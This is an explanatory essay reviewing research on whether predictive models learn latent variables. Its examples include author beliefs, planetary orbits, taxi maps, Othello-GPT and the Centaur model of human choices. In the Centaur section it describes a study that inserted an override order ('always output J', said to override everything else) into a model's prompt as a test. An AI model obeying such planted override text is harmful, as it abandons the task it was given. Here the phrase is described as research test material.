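Andreas's network kept to one set in 64% of its articles (31% + 33%). If his encyclopedia resembled the simplified one, this result rules out a predictor that uses only one or two statements. Predictive accuracy could not have ruled that out. The result does not rule out a predictor that uses five statements, but five are nearly enough to identify the author's type. An ideal observer who had read five would name the right type in 47 of 48 cases (97.9%), so the probe's 98% accuracy would be about as high as possible.

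Verbatim recall is a poor explanation for these results. If each set had 50 statements, there would be 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) possible A-type articles. Only about 3,300 of them would be in the training data, so a new article would soon differ from all of them.

### Whether good prediction requires an author variable

The best predictor of the simplified encyclopedia can also be written as a rule that never mentions authors. If both sets have appeared, the rule assigns each a probability of 1/2 for the next statement. If only one set has appeared, in k statements, the rule assigns that set a probability of (1 + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ). A network that followed this rule would need only a counter for k and a switch to record whether both sets have appeared.

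Yet the counter and the switch contain exactly the information that identifies the author. After k statements from A and none from B, the odds of an A-type author against an O-type author are 2ᵏ to 1, so the odds can be calculated from the counter. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes a similar point about another task, in which an ideal predictor needs to track only the log-odds of a hidden cause, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is present to the probability that it is absent. In the encyclopedia, the log-odds of an A-type author over an O-type one rise by ln 2 with each further statement from A. An author variable and a statistic that serves prediction are therefore equivalent here, because either can be calculated from the other.

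Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a more general version of this idea. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. A belief state is a list of the probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. (The "belief" is that of an ideal observer, not of a writer.) If η is the belief state, written as a row of numbers, and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing x changes η to

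η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one. Andreas's encyclopedia is the special case in which the hidden state is the author and never changes.

In one experiment the process had three tokens and three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the possible points formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens, then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its last layer to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting alone had not produced it.

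Another experiment used a process in which different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same, and starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network could discard the first bit and still predict the second as well as possible, but it could not then predict the third. The trained transformer represented belief states differently even when they gave the same prediction. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states could be read only from all layers together.

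The results from Shai and colleagues are good evidence that next-token training can lead a network to keep information about hidden states that it will need only later. In principle, this applies to authors too. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the different users represented in training data as separate components of one process, so that a model has to work out both which user it is reading and what state that user is in. They did not test this, and their largest process had five hidden states. They also probed the transformers' representations without intervening on them, so they did not test whether the transformers used those representations to update beliefs.

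Neither theory nor later work guarantees that a model will have a separate variable for each author. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) concludes that a finite list of numbers can be enough for prediction, but that its dynamics can be recovered only up to a change of coordinates, so no single number in the list has to represent the author. More encouragingly, *I Predict Therefore I Am* proves that, under stated conditions, learned representations approximate the logarithms of the probabilities of hidden concepts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that a network that predicts imperfectly can pass standard tests for a world model and still have an incoherent internal state.

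### When counting is easier than identifying the author

A network may also learn a good rule that does without a stored list of authors. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied artificial documents with hidden topics, which play the part of Andreas's authors. Each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the K words of a vocabulary, and every word of a document comes independently from the same topic. A specialised predictor knows all D topics and adds up their predictions, weighted by how probable each topic is. The alternative needs no knowledge of the topics. If word a has appeared Cₐ times among the first t words of the document, it gives a the probability

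(Cₐ + 1)/(t + K).

The two strategies give different results on documents about new topics. With 64 words and 32 topics, a trained transformer matched the specialised predictor on familiar topics but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones. With 8,192 topics, the transformer followed the counting rule on both. When there are many topics, a transformer also tends to learn the counting rule first. In a run with 512 topics, its predictions for new topics improved early in training, then deteriorated as it specialised.

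Cagnetta and Christensen derive how much text a learner needs in order to specialise. With D topics, K different words and N training documents of T words each, even an ideal learner's log loss exceeds the specialised predictor's by about D(K − 1)/(2NT), so the number of training words has to be much larger than D × K. Suppose Andreas's encyclopedia had 100 different statements, 50 in each set. If we treat each statement as a word, the network would have three topics to learn and 100,000 training words, and the excess loss would be about 0.0015 nats. The network therefore had ample text to learn the types of author.

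The output of Andreas's network is also much closer to what inference about the author would produce than to what counting would. After nine different statements from A, the counting rule still gives every unmentioned statement, from A or B, a probability of 1/109. It gives set A as a whole a probability of only 59/109, or 54%. Articles written by this rule would stay within one set 0.3% of the time, compared with 64% for the network's articles.

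Individual writers on the web are much harder to learn. If everyone wrote a single document, D would equal N, and the number of training words per quantity to learn would be T/K. For documents of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 0.02, far too little to learn each writer separately. But real writers resemble one another, unlike the topics in this theory, which are unrelated. A model can therefore pool the documents of people who think alike, so it more plausibly learns types of author than individuals.

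### Encyclopedias that no reader could tell apart

Even unlimited text does not always reveal what kinds of author produced it. A second encyclopedia might have only two types of author, again equally common. Each type favours a different set, taking about 91% of its statements from that set and 9% from the other. If every article had two or three statements, this encyclopedia would be statistically identical to the simplified one with A-type, B-type and O-type authors, so no predictor could learn which it was reading. With four statements per article, the two would differ, because all four statements would come from the same set in 71% of articles by the three types and 68% of articles by the two.

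General results on such mixtures support this. Cagnetta and Christensen explain that three words per document are enough to determine the topics, though not their names, if there are no more topics than words in the vocabulary and no topic is a weighted combination of the others. The simplified encyclopedia breaks the last condition, because an O-type author is exactly an even mixture of an A-type and a B-type. Under a variant of their condition that considers pairs of statements, five statements per article are enough to determine the author types, and Andreas's articles had ten.

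But even then the text determines only how often an author of each type writes each statement. An O-type article might be the work of one person who believes everything, or of an A-type and a B-type author who toss a coin for each line. The text would be the same, so representing one of these explanations instead of the other would not improve prediction. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, with a generator as flexible as a pretrained language model, the classical conditions for a unique solution usually fail, so many divisions into hidden sources produce the same text.

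A predictor that knows the types perfectly can still be wrong about a particular author. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses a mixture of two sources to show that even an ideal predictor becomes overconfident when the text so far happens to fit the wrong source. In the simplified encyclopedia, one O-type article in 256 begins with nine statements from the same set. The ideal predictor then assigns a probability of 1025/1026 to the next statement coming from that set, although the author will choose the set by tossing a coin. If the statement comes from the other set, the loss is 6.9 nats. A byline would help the predictor in this case, but more training on the same kind of text would not.

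### Beliefs without goals

The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no desires. They don't write to persuade or amuse anybody, and they never choose between actions. The same training data could also come from authors who agreed about everything, if A were a list of facts about animals, B were a list of facts about plants, and the O-type authors wrote about both. The network would learn the same hidden state, but it would represent a topic instead of a belief. Andreas's experiment therefore shows that a network can infer and use a latent variable that shapes a whole document, but that variable is a belief only because of how he describes the data.

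Giving the authors goals would create a further ambiguity. If some authors believed the statements in A but wrote only statements from B to mislead their readers, their articles would be indistinguishable from those of sincere B-type authors. Andreas suggests that beliefs and desires can in general be distinguished because, although both influence what an agent does, only beliefs depend on what the agent has observed. This test can't be applied to the encyclopedia, which never reports what its authors have seen, but stories and news reports often contain this information.

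Andreas's evidence about desires comes from experiments by Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the test questions, so the model must have adjusted to the kind of person who seemed to be answering. It is less clear whether the model represented that person's aim, because text by professors and conspiracy theorists differs in style and subject as well as purpose, and a shortcut based on style could shift the answers in the same direction. Andreas cites stronger evidence for simpler intentions, including a single unit in a network trained on product reviews that tracked the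 reviewer's attitude.

None of this makes the network as a whole an agent, as Andreas says explicitly. Its articles contradict one another, so it has no coherent view even of its toy world. He extends the point to any language model trained on text by people who disagree. Such a model's beliefs belong to the particular agents it models in context, and he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given statement. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) places his argument alongside the view that language models simulate characters, which other researchers have since applied to chatbots.

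## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Simulated orbits are a good way to test whether accurate prediction requires a model of the process behind the data, because planets have no beliefs or goals and the researcher knows the exact law that moves them.

The history of astronomy suggests that it doesn't. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted positions very well without explaining why planets follow them. Isaac Newton later proposed that the sun and a planet, with masses m₁ and m₂ and at a distance r, attract each other with the force

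F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, which also answers questions that the ellipses cannot, such as how hard the sun pulls. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The training data recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate axis divided into 7,000 bins and one token per bin. The transformer learned to predict the next token, and on new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a predictor that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, the transformer's error was 3.7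 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.0 × 10⁻² for the other predictor.

Recall cannot explain this accuracy, because the solar systems were new. But a network could predict orbits well either by fitting ellipses or by calculating forces, so the accuracy does not show which method it uses.

### The inductive bias probe

Any set of examples is compatible with many rules, so a learner that goes beyond its examples must favour some rules over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on it when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe tests this from the network's answers alone. (Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it does not read activations.)

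Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five squares. The walker starts on square 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end on square 2. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the supposed state φ(x) that a sequence x leads to. Here it is the walker's square.
2. Invent 100 small tasks that depend only on the state. Each task gives every square a random label, 0 or 1, and provides 100 labelled sequences.
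3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means training it further on those examples.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other sequences.

If m(x) is a copy's answer for x, the two scores are based on

P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

averaged over the tasks. One measures whether the network respects the state by treating sequences that lead to the same square alike, and the other whether it distinguishes different squares. Both are needed, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect the state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Their transformer always predicted a legal move on the five-square line, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states.

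For orbits, the supposed state consists of the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. In each task, the transformer has to predict a weighted sum of these quantities, and its answers are compared with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers often differed even when the states were very similar. If it extrapolated from the same state as the oracle, its answers would be similar for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle's.

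### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two known points with the most similar states did well, so the examples contained enough information to make good predictions.

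In a larger test they used 10,000 simulated systems, each with one planet and one sun. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a network could hardly infer it from positions. They therefore included two known forces from every test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the transformer's predictions, on five random samples of 1,000 points:

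| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Only two of the formulas mention the distance at all. The oracle's predictions led the same program to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network contains five other laws. All five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function, and a search for short formulas gives unstable results when no short formula fits.

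Training on text about Newton's law may not help either. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying the numbers were forces. Most of the chatbots' estimates for the other positions were poor, although their training text surely contained the law many times.

### The reply: ellipses or forces

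*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. They had divided space into 7,000 bins, each starting with a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate r, let alone 1/r². They acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form. The accuracy of the predicted orbits suggests that the network did have more exact information about position somewhere.

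Their own transformers had three assumptions built in. The first was spatial smoothness, which they secured by using coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. This made small errors grow until planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the training inputs to teach the network to correct such errors, which gave it stability. The third assumption, temporal locality, is that the next position depends only on the immediate past. For a short interval Δt and a sun of mass M, Newton's law gives approximately

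r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun. All their planets orbited the same sun, so the last two positions were enough to determine the next.

The transformer with smoothness and stability but not locality could use up to 100 earlier positions. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the transformer to two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

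The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The network that predicted better had therefore learned less about the law that produced the data. A procedure that fits a new ellipse to each new orbit does generalise, although Liu, Sanborn and colleagues compare it to memorisation. It is closer to a shortcut that works very well for orbits but would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine and leaves its ellipse. Newton's law would still give the spacecraft's path once the thrust was added.

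These results show that a transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, so the original failure did not come from a general limit of transformers. They are weaker evidence that the network uses this representation, because the researchers relied on linear probes. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* also claims that learning the law is impossible without such built-in assumptions, but a few failed set-ups cannot establish that.

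### A map of Manhattan

An earlier study found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in street navigation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks.

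All of them passed the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. But predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 represents nothing about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

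They therefore looked at longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes to different places. They also forced the taxi onto detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones:

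| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers reconstructed a street map from routes that the random-walk model generated. The map contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers, and they concluded that even this model was far from having recovered the city's map.

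Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the represented position to an intersection next to the destination, the model predicted the turn leading to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. In another test they inserted an intersection and a turn, and the representation of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

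The model's errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position on this map. It represented thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, so activating one partly activated others. On unusually long routes, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could then make an illegal turn more likely. Removing this interference reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63–90%, depending on the type of error.

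Beckmann and colleagues also explain the low compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model represented the correct shared intersection after both routes. The failures came later, on difficult continuations, and moving the destination further away was enough to lower the score from 0.983 to 0.167. This is strong evidence against the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map, but not against the same claim about the models trained on shortest routes, which did much worse and failed after far fewer detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective also produced a more consistent map and better handling of detours than ordinary next-token training.

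### The board inside Othello-GPT

The Othello studies appear to conflict with the inductive bias probe even more directly. In the original study, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They could read the board from the model's activations and change its moves by editing that board. After an edit, its predicted moves had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so the model cannot have been recalling moves from similar games.

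Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to find the board, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. A linear probe was about 75% accurate when it classified discs as black or white, but 99.6% accurate when it classified them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board in seven language models of different designs.

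Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that an Othello transformer, which predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, did not rely on the board when it learned new tasks. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures.

Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. Li and colleagues tested whether the network contains the board and uses it to predict moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether the board guides what the network learns next from 100 examples. A network can contain the board along with much other information, and a small task may be easier to fit using that other information.

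The errors support this explanation. The transformer was worse at distinguishing two boards if they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than if they did not (0.63). It was trained to predict moves, and such boards are interchangeable for that purpose until later in the game. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Similar representations are not necessarily identical, and a probe like Nanda and colleagues', which needed about 100,000 examples to settle, can separate some that a network fine-tuned on 100 examples would probably treat alike. Previous training on Othello also raised accuracy from 75% to 96% when the task was only to say which colour had more discs on the board.

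The training data also matter. On the compression test, Li and colleagues' model trained on random games scored 0.98, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Expert players avoid most legal positions, so a model can learn less about the rules from their games.

### Goals without an agreed law

To test in the same way whether a model grasps people's goals, a researcher would have to define the state in advance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues say this requirement limits their method even for physics and games. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found that a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organised the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, where a human analyst would have expected single cells. Motives don't even have a standard description to start from. Marta, for example, may want the sea, a rest or a day away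 from her family.

The inductive bias probe could still be adapted to her case. The supposed state would be whether a traveller wants the sea or the mountains, and each small task would assign labels that depend only on that. If the fine-tuned copies treated stories about the same wish alike despite different wording, and the stories did not share words such as "beach", this would be evidence that the network groups stories by wish. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the network might have no model of wishes, or it might divide them up differently from the researcher, as Othello-GPT did with disc colours.

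Predictions about people can also be Keplerian, extending a pattern without explaining it. If Marta has taken the coast bus every Saturday, a predictor that expects her to take it again may do as well as one that infers why she goes, and perhaps better. Their predictions differ when circumstances change. If the beach closes, the first would still predict the coast, whereas the second, having inferred that she wants to swim, might predict a lake in the mountains. But her goal doesn't determine what she does after such a change in the way Newton's law determines what happens in physics. She could reasonably swim in the lake, walk along the shore or stay at home.

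An explicit destination avoids this difficulty. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18°. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi often failed to reach distant destinations. The model therefore represents a goal and uses it to predict actions, but it did not have to infer the goal, because the destination was named at the start of every route.

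Researchers could make the task harder by simulating travellers, choosing what each one wants, and leaving those wishes out of the text. For real people, they have to compare a model with rival psychological theories instead, as in the work on Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in experiments.

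## Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Many of the experiments gave participants a goal, such as winning points. Centaur might therefore predict their choices from what they want, or only from habits visible in the record.

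### Experiments as text

Psych-101 contains one text per participant, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. Double angle brackets mark every choice. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly between slot machines B and C to win as many points as possible. One text records that the participant pressed C and got −8 points, pressed B and got 0, pressed B again and got 1, and so on. In other experiments, participants chose between lotteries, forecast the weather from tarot cards or picked the odd one out of three objects.

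Binz and colleagues left Llama's weights unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. The training loss counted only the tokens inside the brackets, so Centaur learned to predict the choices rather than the instructions or payouts. The researchers also tested it by its average log loss on participants' responses alone.

### New participants and new experiments

For the first test, they set aside 10% of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 specialised models, mostly from psychology, such as formulas for how people learn from rewards. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Three further tests used experiments that Psych-101 does not contain:

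| What was new | Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Those in Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | Treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

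The figures are log losses in nats. For new participants, Centaur's 0.44 means that it typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% (e⁻⁰·⁴⁴), compared with 56% for Llama. On the logic questions, the typical probability was only 19%, up from 15% for Llama. The gap in the three-option experiment is wide largely because the specialised model did poorly. Its loss was close to the 1.10 nats expected from random guessing among three options. The researchers had fitted it to a two-option task, and almost nothing it learned there carried over.

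The specialised models were also at a disadvantage with new participants. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everybody, but psychologists usually fit such models to each individual, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur could adapt to each person because its prompt included that person's session so far.

Even so, this is substantial evidence of generalisation. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model also captured behaviour in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, more consistently than smaller models and models without fine-tuning. People tend to take longer when a choice is less predictable. Although Centaur was not trained on response times, the paper reports that a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58% of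 the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 40% for one based on Llama's.

Verbatim recall is unlikely to explain Centaur's predictions. The held-out sessions were not in the fine-tuning data, and a check found no sign that Llama had memorised any of the experiments during its original training. The remaining explanations are a shortcut, a model of what participants were trying to do, or a mixture of the two.

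### A player who mostly repeats herself

A simple habit can predict many of the choices of a person who has a goal. Suppose Ana plays 100 rounds on machines B and C and wants to win as often as possible. B pays out in 80% of rounds and C in 20%, until the rates swap after round 50. Ana starts on B, tries C once in round 21 and goes straight back to B. She later notices that B now pays out less often, and from round 57 she plays only C.

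A rule that always predicts Ana's previous choice is right in 96 of the 99 rounds after the first, or 97%. If the rule gives repetition a probability of 0.97, its log loss is 0.14 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. But the rule doesn't use the payouts or Ana's wish to win. It would be just as accurate if she had pressed the same keys because she liked the machines' music.

The rule fails in rounds 21, 22 and 57, which reveal the most about what she is trying to do. A predictor that expected her to leave a machine that had stopped paying might get round 57 right, but this would raise accuracy only from 97% to 98%.

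### Taking the task out of the prompt

To find out how much Centaur depends on such habits, researchers removed parts of its prompt and measured the loss in fit. Like the inductive bias probe for orbits, this method uses only the model's outputs. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated two sources of information. If C₁ … Cₜ are a participant's choices so far and T is everything in the prompt about the task, Centaur's training maximises

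P(Cₜ₊₁ | C₁ … Cₜ, T).

They found that Centaur still outperformed specialised models in some experiments when they left out T entirely, but did worse than those models in others when they left out the choice history. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the sequence of choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made similar tests at Zhejiang University on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one, participants learned from experience which trees to plant in two gardens. The others were a slot-machine task in which the options' payouts were spatially related, a judgement from several cues, and a reward-learning task with several goals or sub-tasks. The researchers altered the input in three ways:

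| Altered input | Prediction if Centaur follows the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions, but a full record of the trials | Near chance, and worse than the specialised models | Better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two |
| The same record after an order always to output J | J every time, unlike the participants | Better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two |
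| Only the sequence of choices | Near chance, and worse than the specialised models | Better than the specialised models on two of the four tasks |

(The news site Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, gave the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A", but the one that Liu and Ding used named the letter J and said that it overrode everything else.)

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But their predictions for the first two tests are questionable. Without its instructions, the record of the garden task still describes each tree, the key the participant pressed, the points that followed and, after a rejection, the points that planting would have earned. A reader could infer from this what the participant was trying to do, so a model could still predict the participant's choices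 better than chance.

The order to output J is a poor test for a different reason. Centaur's task is to predict which key the participant pressed, and the record shows participants pressing other keys. A single press of I shows that the participant isn't obeying the order. After that, neither an agent model nor a choice-history shortcut would predict J because of the order, so the result hardly favours one over the other. The test would be better suited to a chatbot that is supposed to obey its user.

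The third test is more informative because a bare string of keys contains nothing about trees or points. Centaur's success on two tasks therefore shows that choice history alone can be enough to beat a specialised model. Centaur may still use the rest of the prompt when it is available. All three alterations made its predictions significantly worse on all four tasks, which Liu and Ding acknowledge is evidence that it remains sensitive to context.

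Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked at many more experiments and split Xie and Zhu's T into three parts: the instructions I, the stimuli S that participants saw, and the feedback F after each choice. The prediction then becomes

P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S₁ … Sₜ₊₁, F₁ … Fₜ, C₁ … Cₜ).

The strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis is that I, S and F add nothing once the earlier choices are known. A weaker form is that a model needs the familiar layout of the trials but not their content. To test both, Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101. They then replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders, leaving the choices and the layout in place.

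Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the trials made little difference when they were independent, but it mattered when their order depended on earlier responses. A predictor that used only choice history would not show this pattern. The models were smaller than Centaur, though, and the placeholders themselves may have caused some of the loss, since a model can do badly on a strange-looking prompt even if it has lost little that it needs.

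A sharper test would change only the participants' goal. Researchers could ask one group to win points and another to lose them on the same machines. After a first loss, people trying to win should be more likely to switch machines than people trying to lose. If Centaur's predictions showed this difference before the participants' choices had revealed their goal, choice history could not explain it. Researchers have made similarly small changes to stories about false beliefs, which a later section covers.

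### Running Centaur on its own

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate human behaviour as well as predict it. In a prediction test, the model receives a participant's real choices so far and predicts the next one. In a free-running simulation, the researchers draw a choice from the model's probabilities, work out the payout, add both to the prompt and repeat until the session ends. *S1CogBench* (2026), a set of tests for decision models, separates prediction from simulation because the history comes from the participant in the first and from the model in the second.

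Predicting a person's choices is easier than playing alone because the model sees the person's real earlier choices before each prediction. When Ana moves to machine C in round 57, the repetition rule is wrong once, but it is right again in round 58 because her move is now in the record. When the rule plays by itself, it has only its own choices to repeat. It starts on a random machine and repeats its last choice with probability 0.97, so on average it plays B half the time both before and after the swap. It wins 50 rounds in 100 on average, whereas Ana's choices would win about 76.

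A model whose probabilities were exactly right after every possible history would also produce realistic sessions, but small errors add up. If a model's log loss is 0.05 nats per choice above the best possible, the excess over 100 choices is 5 nats, which makes a typical human session about 150 times (e⁵) less probable under the model than in reality. Prediction tests also rarely cover the situations that a faulty simulation gets into, such as a player still pressing B forty rounds after it stopped giving rewards, because few real players do this.

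Binz and colleagues ran free simulations of three tasks with Centaur. In the horizon task, players make four choices dictated by the experimenter and then one or six free choices between two machines. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar extent. In the treasure hunt with spaceships, as with people, some simulated players tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, others planned ahead using what they had learned about where each spaceship went, and others mixed the two. In the third task, which was to predict other players' moves, Centaur was right about people 64% of the time but about an artificial agent only 35% of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

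Namazova and colleagues, a group led by Sebastian Musslick at Osnabrück University, obtained less favourable results. Their first task resembled Ana's, with two machines that swapped payout rates after round 50. The choices to be predicted came from a simulated learner based on a standard psychological formula, so this part of the study did not compare Centaur directly with people. Centaur predicted these choices better than a version of Llama that had been through post-training but not trained on Psych-101. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stuck to the first machine throughout, and in others it switched between the two as if choosing at random. Llama adapted more like the simulated learner.

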